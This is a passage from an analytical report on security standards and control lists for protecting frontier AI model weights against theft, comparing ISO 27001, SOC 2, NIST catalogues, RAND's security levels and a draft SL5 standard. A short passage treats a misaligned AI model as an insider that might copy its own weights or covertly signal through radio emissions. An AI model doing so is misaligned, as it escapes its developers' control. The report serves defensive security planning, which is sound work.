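Because one control may fail without compromising the overall protection, NIST encourages organisations to group controls by purpose and assess whether each group works as intended. For a government system, a senior official reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk and allow the system to operate. NIST does not certify anyone, and a private company that adopts SP 800-53 voluntarily does not need an outside assessment.

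An assessment against SP 800-53 allows a better comparison than the other two, because every organisation at the same level starts from the same published list of controls. Its levels are based on the harm a failure would cause, whereas RAND's are based on the attackers a system could stop. The two often agree, since attackers with large budgets tend to go after valuable targets, but even the high baseline is not designed specifically to counter espionage. All three baselines (low, moderate and high) include training staff to recognise insider threats, but none includes training about advanced persistent threats, the skilled and patient attackers who are often state-backed. The baselines also omit one-way network links, which RAND suggests at SL4 to keep an intruder from rewriting the monitoring logs.

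### FedRAMP, SP 800-171, SP 800-172 and CMMC

The US government uses SP 800-53 as the basis for several narrower schemes.

FedRAMP applies NIST SP 800-53 to cloud services that federal agencies buy. It has its own versions of the low, moderate and high baselines, which set many of the values that SP 800-53 leaves each organization to choose. Independent assessors usually check the service, and an agency can then rely on an assessment that another agency has accepted.

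SP 800-171 covers companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as some technical drawings. NIST wrote it for agencies to put into their contracts. Its requirements derive from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, and SP 800-171A is the guide for assessing them.

SP 800-172 adds stricter requirements for information that advanced persistent threats are likely to target. Of these documents, it is closest to RAND's approach because it starts from a type of attacker.

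CMMC is the Department of Defense's scheme for checking that its contractors meet the requirements of SP 800-171 and SP 800-172. It has three levels, and at the highest, the department's own assessors inspect the contractor.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, refers readers to the agency's general security documents. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts that framework for developers of the largest models. The 2025 version adds resources on protecting model weights. The profile's minimum steps for all users include setting limits on acceptable risk and testing models for dangerous capabilities, but they don't include its section on weight protection. A developer could therefore meet the profile's minimum without working through its advice on weights.

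### Two-person approval under each standard

These standards leave much open about two-person approval, which RAND requires in a strict form. At SL3, several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy of the full weights before it is made, even when the copy is for setting up a new data centre. Changes to sensitive code need two approvals, and the company must close every way around that rule, such as a command that forces a change through or direct access to the files.

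ISO/IEC 27001 has no control that requires two-person approval. The nearest is the Annex A control on segregation of duties, which requires companies to divide conflicting tasks between people. The Art of Service, a company that maps security standards onto each other, matches NIST's separation-of-duties control to this one and to another on privileged access rights. A developer could comply by having its security team grant access to the weights and its engineers use it, but an engineer with access could still copy the weights alone. If the developer's own risk assessment leads it to adopt two-person approval, it enters the rule in its statement of applicability, and the auditor can then check it.

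SOC 2 works in much the same way. Its access criteria mention segregation of duties but leave the method to the company. If a developer includes two-person approval for weight access among its controls, a Type II report covers whether staff followed it. If the developer leaves it out, the accountant would have no reason to report the absence, as long as other controls meet the criteria.

SP 800-53 does contain the control, under the name dual authorization. Its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve commands or actions that the organisation specifies. A related control, in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, covers changes to parts of a system and is close to RAND's rule for sensitive code. Under it, both approvers should have the skill to judge whether a change is correct. NIST suggests rotating approvers to reduce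 the risk of collusion, and warns that dual authorization could cause problems when safety requires an immediate response.

However, none of NIST's three baselines includes dual authorization for commands. A developer could implement all 370 controls in the high baseline and still let one engineer copy the weights. The moderate and high baselines do include separation of duties, but a small organization may substitute more frequent audits, role-specific training or stronger staff screening. A developer that adopts dual authorization must still specify which actions require it. One company might write "any copy of the weights", and another only "deletion of backups". Both could truthfully report that they had implemented the control.

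Among the related standards, SP 800-172 is the one that firmly requires dual authorization, meaning approval by two people. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, it applies to critical or sensitive operations affecting the protected information. The organisation has some say in what counts as critical, but it would be hard to argue that copying the whole model does not. The Department of Defense took 24 requirements from SP 800-172 when it settled the highest level of CMMC in 2024, but left this one out. A contractor can therefore pass an inspection at that level without dual authorization.

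### The case for relying on these standards

The best argument for the established standards is that they already have a working system of assessment. ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST SP 800-53 both date from 2005, and thousands of people professionally assess companies against them. These assessors have seen how security programmes fail in practice. RAND's security levels have no comparable profession.

The age of the established standards is an advantage mainly because they have been revised over time. NIST updates its baselines as attacks and technology develop, and it puts proposed changes through public review. Hundreds of organisations have had a chance to point out controls that are unclear or useless. RAND based its benchmarks on about thirty interviews and expected them to need correction.

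Large customers also demand the certificates. A bank that wants to use a language model will often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate before it signs, so the developer loses sales if it has neither. Developers face no such pressure to keep voluntary promises about weights. Certificates also help developers assess their own suppliers. RAND expects a developer at SL2 to review the security of every supplier, and at SL3 any supplier whose staff or software could reach sensitive material has to be as secure as the developer. A company with hundreds of suppliers cannot inspect them all itself, but certificates at least help it sort them.

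Evidence collected for one standard is useful for others. The Art of Service maps the dual authorization requirement of SP 800-172 to 33 controls in 17 other frameworks and notes that a company with one of these already has a starting point. Such mappings save work, but they are approximate; the match with segregation of duties, for example, is weak.

RAND's experts disagreed about many measures, but they overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security foundations matter, because a security team needs them to monitor its systems and respond to incidents. The general standards largely cover these foundations, which include knowing which devices and accounts exist, removing access when people leave, keeping logs, and having a plan for a breach. A special interface to the weights does not make up for failures in these areas.

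This is a good case for treating the standards as a floor, but a weaker one for using them to measure protection against theft, because so much of the result depends on the company's choices about risk, scope and how to fill in the blanks the standards leave. Defenders of the standards can reply that every company's systems differ and that only the company knows them well enough to choose. RAND partly accepts this. The disagreement is over whether outsiders should accept the company's choice of which attackers to plan for when the public would bear much of the harm.

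### The certificates developers hold

The large developers already hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates or SOC 2 reports. Anthropic's trust portal has listed an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports, and a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard on how an organisation manages its AI systems, which is not mainly about security. OpenAI has advertised a SOC 2 Type II report for its API and its business versions of ChatGPT. Google's cloud division, which sells access to the Gemini models, has long held ISO/IEC 27001 certification and provides SOC 2 reports to its customers.

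These listings show little about the five environments in which RAND wants developers to protect their models. OpenAI's listing names products, which suggests that the audit centres on the systems that serve customers. Those systems hold copies of the weights, so some of the controls that the auditors tested probably protect them. The training clusters, the research environment and the stores of unreleased models may be outside the scope, because no customer data passes through them. A public listing normally doesn't show whether they are. The scope on the ISO certificate and the system description in the SOC 2 report would give more detail, but even a scope that covers "the development of AI models" doesn't show which clusters the auditors sampled.

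Under FedRAMP, one company's model can run inside another company's assessed system. For example, Amazon and Google both offer Anthropic's Claude to US agencies through cloud services authorised at the high level. That authorisation is evidence about the security of the copies in those government clouds, but not of the machines on which Anthropic trains its models.

To judge whether a certificate is relevant to weight theft, an outsider could ask the developer for its scope, the entries in the statement of applicability or SOC 2 report that concern access to weights, and a list of the places where full copies of the weights exist. This information would be more useful than the name of the standard, but it would also help an attacker, so developers have a reason to share it only with a regulator or an auditor.

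### Where the standards fall on RAND's levels

RAND refers to several outside standards in its benchmarks, but each is only one item in a longer list.

| Level | Standards that RAND refers to |
|---|---|
| SL1 | "Traditional" stage of the US government's Zero Trust Maturity Model |
| SL2 | "Initial" stage of the same model; NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | "Advanced" stage; the measures in SP 800-171 or equivalent; the measures in CMMC Level 3 once final |
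| SL4 | "Optimal" stage; controls on a par with FedRAMP High; Level 3 of SLSA, a scheme for proving how software was built |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information |

Zero trust means that a network checks every user and device each time, even those already inside. It is the only outside standard that RAND raises step by step through the first four levels. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2 appears in RAND's overview tables or in the detailed benchmarks in its Appendix B. Much of what they usually cover, such as access control, staff training, supplier reviews and incident response, resembles SL1 and SL2. A company with either certificate has probably done a good part of that work, but it may not have met RAND's specific demands, such as keeping weights off laptops or requiring hardware security keys.

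RAND does not ask for certification. At SL3 it recommends the measures in CMMC Level 3 but not the inspection, and at SL4 it recommends FedRAMP High's controls but not necessarily the authorisation. This makes sense as advice to a security team, but outsiders who want proof that the measures are in place lose the part of these schemes that provides it.

Meeting a standard that RAND cites for a security level also does not mean meeting the level itself. SP 800-171 compliance is only one of many SL3 requirements, and a compliant developer may still lack two independent security layers or an outside red team with employee credentials. Similarly, a cloud service can hold FedRAMP High authorisation while many customers share its buildings and machines. At SL4, RAND rules out any cloud arrangement that doesn't give the developer's hardware at least a room of its own, and it doubts that a standard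 cloud service could provide the isolation it wants. When RAND's report came out, FedRAMP's high baseline also allowed 30 days for security updates, longer than the 21 days RAND allows production systems at SL2.

For the tamper-resistant devices at SL5, RAND asks for a casing that meets Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, but that standard has only four levels. RAND also says the standard may not be enough and advises developers to consult national security agencies.

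Ordinary commercial certificates no longer apply at SL5. RAND instead points to the published specifications for the secure rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence, and tells developers to ask the responsible agencies for the rest. It does not require government accreditation, which a company could not easily obtain on its own because an agency normally has to sponsor the room.

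## Control lists written for model weights

A third group wants to combine the security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined for RAND in 2024 with the established standards. Its members use the levels to define the attacker and take the controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, because assessors already know how to check those controls.

Control lists for model weights can be written as overlays to NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST lets any organisation or community write an overlay and fill in the values that the catalogue leaves blank. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains such a set of controls for SL3, and Thiergart and colleagues have written a first draft for SL5. NIST is preparing its own overlays for AI systems in general.

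| | RAND, SL3 | Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 | NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to stop | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No particular attacker |
| Controls | 262 | 43 so far | Not settled |
| Stage | Published in August 2026 | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 |
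| Timing | Six to 12 months to implement | Ready for use by 2028/2029 | Final versions planned for 2027 |

### RAND's controls for SL3

The SL3 set covers the same attackers, criminal syndicates and insiders, as the third security level defined in 2024. RAND adapted the set's 262 controls from NIST SP 800-53. The set is longer than NIST's low baseline and shorter than its high baseline. Companies that have prepared cloud services for US government customers have worked with control lists of this size.

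RAND aimed the controls at 31 attack vectors that it rates as highly feasible. Its 2024 list has 38, eight of which probably need a state's resources. The new set is close in size to the remaining 30, so it probably covers roughly the attacks that experts in 2024 thought a criminal syndicate or an insider could carry out.

When controls are tied to attacks, a developer can see what it gives up by leaving a control out, and can propose a substitute that stops the same attack. An outsider can look for attacks that no control addresses. RAND has published a separate table of controls for model weights that works this way. One entry calls for encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised staff. It lists the threats that these measures should reduce, such as model theft and attacks through the AI supply chain, and gives a short reason. The threats come partly from lists kept by OWASP,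 a non-profit that catalogues software risks. A table like this does not estimate how much a control lowers the attacker's chances. Encryption and restricted access, for example, do little against an authorised engineer who has taken a bribe.

The new set differs from the 2024 SL3 benchmark mainly in form. The older benchmark, which RAND offered as a rough guide, mixed exact deadlines with references to other standards and descriptions of results, such as two independent security layers. RAND calls the 2026 set a standardised framework. Because its controls come from one catalogue, an assessor can start from NIST's published procedures for checking them, and a developer that already collects evidence for SP 800-53 can reuse some of it.

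A list of separate controls is a poor way to express whether two security layers are independent, because that depends on how the whole system fits together. An assessor working through the list would also need to test the layers together.

RAND designed the set so that developers could put it in place step by step within six to 12 months. The time will vary by developer, since a company that keeps its weights in two places has far less to do than one with copies in a dozen clusters and on customers' premises. It makes sense to delete unnecessary copies first, so that every other control has fewer places to cover.

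### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the Task Force, which started in March 2025. Thiergart and colleagues describe a technical group of 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators, and a separate group of executives who gave advice. They thank the deputy security chief of Anthropic, the security chief of OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but note that these people do not necessarily endorse the text. As with RAND's interviewees, many contributors work for companies that would have to pay to meet the standard.

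The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 quickly if they decide they need it, but it doesn't expect them to operate at that level now. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the time for the switch at three to six months, and the standard puts it at six months. The preparations should be complete by 2028 or 2029.

That date comes from a forecast about AI. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to automating its own AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. They argue that at this stage a frontier model's value comes more from doing research inside the company than from answering customers.

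The forecast also shapes the design. Under RAND's 2024 version of SL5, a developer could serve a model to the public only with a tamper-resistant device that did not yet exist. The SL5 standard mostly avoids the need for this device because its network supports only development, training and internal use. A developer could still sell access to other models on other machines. But if its best model continues to earn most of its money from customers, the developer will have to choose between protecting that model at SL5 and selling access to it.

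#### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

The 43 controls leave out most of what a developer would need for SL5. The first version of the standard covers measures that a company has to begin years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to take ordinary measures from existing high-security baselines. Later versions are meant to build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers cloud services for classified information.

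Chip security features are the clearest example of a control that can't be added quickly. A chip maker has to design them in before manufacture, and a customer who asks afterwards must wait for a later generation. Buildings that meet the US government's rules for secret intelligence work take a long time to plan and construct. A company also can't quickly hire and vet enough people for the most sensitive posts.

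The controls belong to ten of the catalogue's 20 families:

| Family | Controls | Example of what the standard adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Run only approved and signed code next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Make AI chips prove their identity before they exchange data |
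| Physical protection | 3 | Put double-door vestibules at every entrance |
| Program management | 1 | Adjust the monitoring of staff to the sensitivity of their post |
| Personnel security | 3 | Sort every post into one of five sensitivity levels |
| Acquisition | 5 | Write security features into contracts for chips |
| Supply chain | 9 | Protect chips against tampering from design to installation |
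| System and communications protection | 11 | Cap the data that can leave the machines holding the weights |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed |

All but one of the 43 controls come from SP 800-53. The exception, an inventory of suppliers, comes from a NIST guide to supply chain risk. About a quarter of the controls mostly direct the developer to that guide and add little that is specific to AI. The original work is in the controls for networks, chips and staff.

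#### How the design works

Thiergart and colleagues divide the developer's systems into zones. The outer zone is the SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites if they all meet the SL5 requirements. Links between sites pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

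The SL5 network contains areas called weight enclaves, the only places where machines may handle the protected weights directly. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings take place there. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Research experiments that an AI model designs and runs itself take place on confined machines elsewhere in the SL5 network.

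Each enclave has to fit in one building, and staff carry encrypted disks to move weights to another enclave. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative example, they suggest that sites could exchange training updates on disks once a day.

The standard also requires buildings to contain signals, to stop spies from reconstructing data from what computers emit. It forbids wireless devices and, as far as safety rules allow, windows. Racks that process the weights need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced AI model might deliberately use such emissions to communicate.

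Only people at the highest of the five sensitivity levels may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The developer re-examines people at the lowest level every 18 months and people at the highest every 13. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private firms can lawfully use, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be sufficient for SL5. They think developers may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws.

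They use this weakness to justify two-person approval, which NIST's baselines do not require for commands. Like NIST, they let each developer decide which actions need approval from two people, but they tell developers to focus on actions that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. At least one of the two approvers for any operation on the weights must hold the highest sensitivity level. Cryptography or an approval system has to enforce the rule. A developer could still make its list of actions too narrow, but it would have trouble leaving out copying the weights.

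#### What current chips cannot do

AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, must decrypt the weights to compute with them. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even after an intruder has taken over the server around it. Data should reach the chip encrypted, and the chip should encrypt it again before the server can see it. The accelerator must also control which parts of its memory the server may read.

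The products on sale do not go that far. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection and the checks on code depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks that processor's protection undermines the accelerator too. Nvidia and other vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, although a state could bribe a technician to open a server.

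Another gap is that signature checks do not restrict the order in which programs run. An intruder who controls the server could run genuine signed programs in an unintended order and assemble the weights from the results.

Thiergart and colleagues see two ways of dealing with it:

- The chip's firmware could check that programs run only in an approved order. A research design of 2024 called Ascend-CC works like this and also removes the main processor from the parts that the developer has to trust.
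- The developer could combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them, alone or together, leaks weights. It would not need the chip maker's help, but it would have much more work of its own.

They do not know whether chips with all the required features will be available in time, or whether either approach can handle real workloads. The 2028/2029 target therefore depends on chipmakers as well as on the companies that train models.

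#### What the first version leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list several uncertainties that affect whether anyone could assess a developer against the standard. They have not set a limit on how much data may leave an enclave. The company's chief security officer or site manager would certify that a building meets the rules, whereas an agency does so for government facilities, and they are unsure whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They require developers to screen incoming data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, but acknowledge that no known method does this reliably against a skilled attacker.

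Besides weights, the standard protects AI research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a protected model, and the answers that come out. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as an insider that might try to copy its own weights. They think defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such a model, but this version of the standard has no measures designed for it.

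### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST began its project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and renamed it in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Before NIST's project began, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had applied NIST's catalogue in guidance for securing AI systems under the agency's risk management process.

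The project covers five uses of AI: adapting and using generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. NIST lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. The overlay for developers is the most relevant to weight theft, but NIST plans to publish it fourth, after a general volume on method and the overlays for predictive and generative AI.

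NIST (2026) explains its method in the outline for predictive AI. The agency starts from its own classification of attacks on AI and matches each attack to controls that would counter it. It then sets aside the controls an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline and adapts the rest to the use in question. Each entry records whether the control belongs to the moderate baseline, which stage of a model's life it applies to, what NIST has changed, and which attack it counters.

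This resembles how RAND ties controls to attacks. But NIST considers the type of attack and not the attacker, so its method doesn't distinguish a syndicate with a million dollars from a state with a billion. In its examples, one company predicts when its machines will need repair and another sorts job applications. Neither is likely to attract a top-priority intelligence operation.

The moderate baseline is a reasonable assumption for companies like these, but it looks too low for a frontier developer, because NIST's rules would call for the high baseline if a leak of the weights could do severe harm. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and says it will revisit it. The outline proposes dozens of controls, including one against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. The list, which NIST describes as incomplete, does not include two-person approval of commands.

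NIST planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), but on 20 October 2026 the project page still listed the January outline as its latest draft.

Other organisations are writing requirements for the data centres where developers keep their weights. In June 2026 ETSI, a European standards body, issued a specification for computing platforms that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the specification calls for protecting models while they are stored, in transit and in use. Customers who share a chip must have separate encryption keys and be unable to access each other's work, and nobody may log in remotely with full administrator rights. ETSI groups the requirements by function, such as access control and auditing, rather than by the strength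 of the attacker.

NIST has its own draft on this subject, SP 800-239. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, it divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, with most of the emphasis on the operator. Such documents could help a developer that rents computing power, but they do little to protect the weights from the developer's own dishonest employees.

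### One control from catalogue to evidence

Both the SL5 standard and NIST's outline include SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration, which directly concerns weight theft. In NIST's catalogue, the control requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving without permission and to test this protection at a frequency it chooses. None of NIST's three baselines includes the control.

| Step | For SC-7(10) |
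|---|---|
| Text in the catalogue | Prevent exfiltration and run exfiltration tests |
| Parameter to fill in | How often to test |
| Change for weights | A hardware limit on all data leaving the enclave |
| Evidence for an assessor | The calculation behind the limit, a map of every way out, transfer records, and an attempt to exceed the limit |

NIST's outline plans only new explanatory text for the control, leaving the requirement unchanged and the blank unfilled. Thiergart and colleagues change much more. They reason that software for detecting suspicious transfers may miss one, while a physical limit on the connection holds even if nobody notices the theft. The limit works only as long as the weights are much larger than the output staff need to send out.

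The control lists also leave the frequency of testing to the developer. They give no figure for the limit on the data transfer rate, only the standard that theft should take too long to be feasible. A developer can calculate a figure by dividing the size of the smallest copy worth stealing by the time the weights must stay secret.

In 2024, RAND advised assuming that a thief could make do with a tenth of a model's full size, which is 100 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. To keep a thief from collecting that much within three years, the developer can let about 33 gigabytes a year leave the enclave, or roughly one kilobyte a second. In plain text, that is around 200 words a second, shared among everyone who uses the enclave. If four enclaves hold the same model, each can send out only a quarter as much, because a thief who had broken into all four could take a different part of the file from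 each.

Because the limit is so tight, Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth. For example, a model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside the enclave, so only the final answer needs to leave. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can also move into the enclave.

An assessor would first examine the calculation, because the assumed size and the three-year period are judgements. A developer that needed more bandwidth could get it by assuming a shorter period. The assessor would then want a map of every route out of the enclave, including cables and the encrypted disks that staff carry between sites, and would check records to confirm that past transfers stayed below the limit.

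The assessor should get administrator rights on a machine inside the enclave and try to send data out faster than the limit allows, because a limit in the network settings looks the same in documents as one in the hardware. If changing a setting lifts the limit, the developer has not met the requirement. The developer should also be able to produce reports of its own tests, run at the frequency it chose.

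The SL5 standard describes how to test chips. Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample to confirm that the server cannot read protected memory, that the chip's proof of identity is valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned code.

As with the older standards, two developers could choose very different limits and both report that they had implemented the control. An outside body could set the values instead, as FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* does for cloud services. For weights, a regulator could publish the formula and fix the number of years, and each developer would calculate the limit from the size of its own model.

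### What SL5 would cost

Bandwidth limits and signed code slow researchers down every day, and nobody has published a reliable total for what this costs developers. Construction costs are easier to estimate. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who led the RAND team that defined the levels, thinks the United States would still be years away from protecting its AI systems if national security suddenly depended on it.

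He doubts that companies will close the gap by themselves, because a developer suffers only a fraction of the harm from a theft or a hidden flaw. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a war, the company's profits do not fall in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't.

Nevo therefore proposes a national programme of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. The work has five parts:

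- **Software:** The NSA would help developers audit the code they depend on. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.
- **Hardware:** The government would share some of its techniques for protecting equipment against tampering, fund research into secure chips and map the supply chain.
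- **Staff:** Agencies would work out how to screen people with access to sensitive systems, possibly with exceptions to employment law like those for the nuclear industry.
- **Buildings:** The Defense or Energy Department would study feasibility and build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Large data centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners, as the Energy Department's national laboratories are.
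- **Operations:** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials. Intelligence agencies would also warn companies about threats.

The quarterly attacks would provide evidence of how well the SL5 controls perform against the attackers they are meant to stop. The control lists do not provide this evidence, and commercial testers can provide little of it because they cannot reproduce many of a state's methods. Without the attacks, an assessor could confirm little more than that the controls were in place.

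Like the Task Force, Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet. He argues that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress, because companies or agencies would adopt them only when they chose to or the government demanded it.

RAND's control set for SL3 uses an existing catalogue and needs no new kind of chip or government-owned building. It does need staff time and changes to how researchers work, which may matter more to a developer than the financial cost.

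### Objections to prescriptive lists

Security teams often object that a detailed list becomes outdated. It omits attacks that nobody had thought of when it was written, and a developer may keep paying for a control that is no longer useful. Supporters of overlays can answer that the writers can change a value or add a control without touching the rest. Thiergart and colleagues call their text a preliminary draft and ask for evidence that would change the requirements. NIST's delays suggest, however, that official lists may not keep pace with AI. A private group can move faster, but its revisions carry less authority.

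RAND itself raised a related worry in 2024, that a company will work through the items on the list and overlook its own weak points. Linking each control to an attack reduces this risk if the company uses the links. A security team that knows why a control is on the list can notice that its own systems give attackers another route to the same result, but a team under pressure to pass an inspection may only check that the control exists.

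Developers can also argue that their systems differ too much for one list. RAND replies that frontier developers' systems are alike, and an overlay still allows substitute controls. But NIST does not require anyone to use its overlays, and it invites organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. A voluntary list like this can help a security team, but it cannot serve as an industry minimum.

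SP 800-239 is voluntary, but Mondaq notes that it could become part of procurement rules, as SP 800-53 did. It encourages companies to use the comment period to secure enough flexibility. Developers have the same incentive to seek flexibility in control lists for model weights, and they are most likely to push against the costly values, such as the limit on outgoing data.

Another objection is that developers who concentrate their security teams on a weights-only list could leave their training methods exposed. A rival that steals those methods may not need the weights, although it would still have to pay for the computing. The SL5 standard partly addresses this by covering research and software. For the methods themselves, RAND has only a descriptive framework for algorithmic insights, with no control list for an assessor to check.

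Preparing for SL5 and activating it later is risky because a developer might discover only after training that a model is dangerous or strategically important. If switching then takes six months, the weights stay under weaker protection just when a state has most reason to want them, and an agent already inside the company can act before the new controls apply. As a partial solution, Nevo proposes using the pilot data centres as emergency shelters for such models. The centres would have to exist by then, and they would be large enough to run a model but not to train its successor.

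## What a level or certificate cannot show

Security levels, certificates and control lists describe the measures a developer has in place. Sceptics doubt that any list of measures can show whether a capable thief would fail. They point to thefts that nobody notices, disagreement among the experts behind the levels, break-ins at certified companies, and attackers who improve faster than the benchmarks.

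### Thefts that nobody notices

If a developer reaches SL4 and then reports no theft for five years, that does not show that SL4 works. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a spy who has the weights gains by keeping quiet. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced persistent threats go on for years before anyone discovers them, so anyone who judged the danger from detected attacks alone would underestimate how often the advanced ones succeed.

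The absence of any publicly known theft is weak evidence of good security if most thefts stay hidden. Suppose, hypothetically, that spies steal model weights from 10 of 100 well-protected developers and 50 of 100 poorly protected ones, and that one theft in five becomes public. Then 98 of the well-protected developers and 90 of the poorly protected ones have clean records, so an outsider can hardly tell the two groups apart by their records. If nine thefts in ten became public, 91 of the well-protected developers would have clean records, compared with 55 of the poorly protected ones.

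A clean record may also mean that nobody has tried to steal the weights. The most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations, so a developer could go years without facing one.

Sceptics can't cite undetected thefts as proof that the levels fail either, so waiting won't settle whether the levels work. Someone has to attack the system on purpose, or at least measure how quickly the security team would notice a theft.

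### Where RAND's experts disagreed

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed on the details of SL3. Some wanted it slightly stricter, some slightly looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what protection is possible at SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from the claim that SL3 measures are enough to stop every attacker to the claim that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. If the first claim is right, paying for SL4 is a waste of money, and if the second is right, no developer can achieve SL5. RAND does not give the number of experts at either extreme, so the range could reflect two outliers or two large camps.

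Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company drastically cuts the number of people with access to them, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The number of people with access matters because a thief can bribe, threaten or impersonate any of them. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of helping a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2 percent with 20 people and 63 percent with 1,000. The real odds are unknown. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the trade-off between access and security, since a researcher who can use the weights without copying them is a much smaller risk. At SL3, RAND caps the number of people who may copy the weights at 20, which is close to what the stricter experts wanted. It also allows up to 100 people to run their own code with limited output,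 which is well above what those experts wanted.

The other dispute, which RAND calls heated, was about limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The SL5 standard relies heavily on these limits. Some experts called them incredibly useful and thought a company could impose them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and very harmful. A developer can settle part of this dispute by measuring how much data its staff and customers need to receive.

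The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to slow down work, hinder collaboration or damage a company's culture. The interviewees from AI companies may have objected more, since these measures would burden their employers, but RAND does not report which interviewees objected.

The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in a level than about which ones protect the weights most, so partial compliance is hard to interpret. If a developer has implemented four-fifths of the SL4 measures, nobody can say with confidence whether it has most of that level's protection or very little.

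The sceptics' argument is strong for SL4 and SL5 but much weaker for the lower levels, where people from government, the security industry and the AI companies mostly agreed on what it takes to stop criminals. A regulator that wanted a minimum standard could use SL2, and probably SL3, without first resolving the dispute about what it takes to stop states.

### Certified companies that lost their secrets

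In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators have linked to China broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The accounts were on Exchange Online, a Microsoft service that had FedRAMP authorisation, ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports.

The main public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The group had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft used to produce the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer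 accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the board finished its review, the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had published a probable cause, admitted to the board in November 2023 that this account was wrong, and corrected it only in March 2024 after repeated questions.

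FedRAMP's assessors examine a defined service, but the stolen key belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had not caught the flaw that connected that system to the service. The board also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft's largest competitors hold FedRAMP authorisations too, so a customer could not have seen this difference by comparing authorisations.

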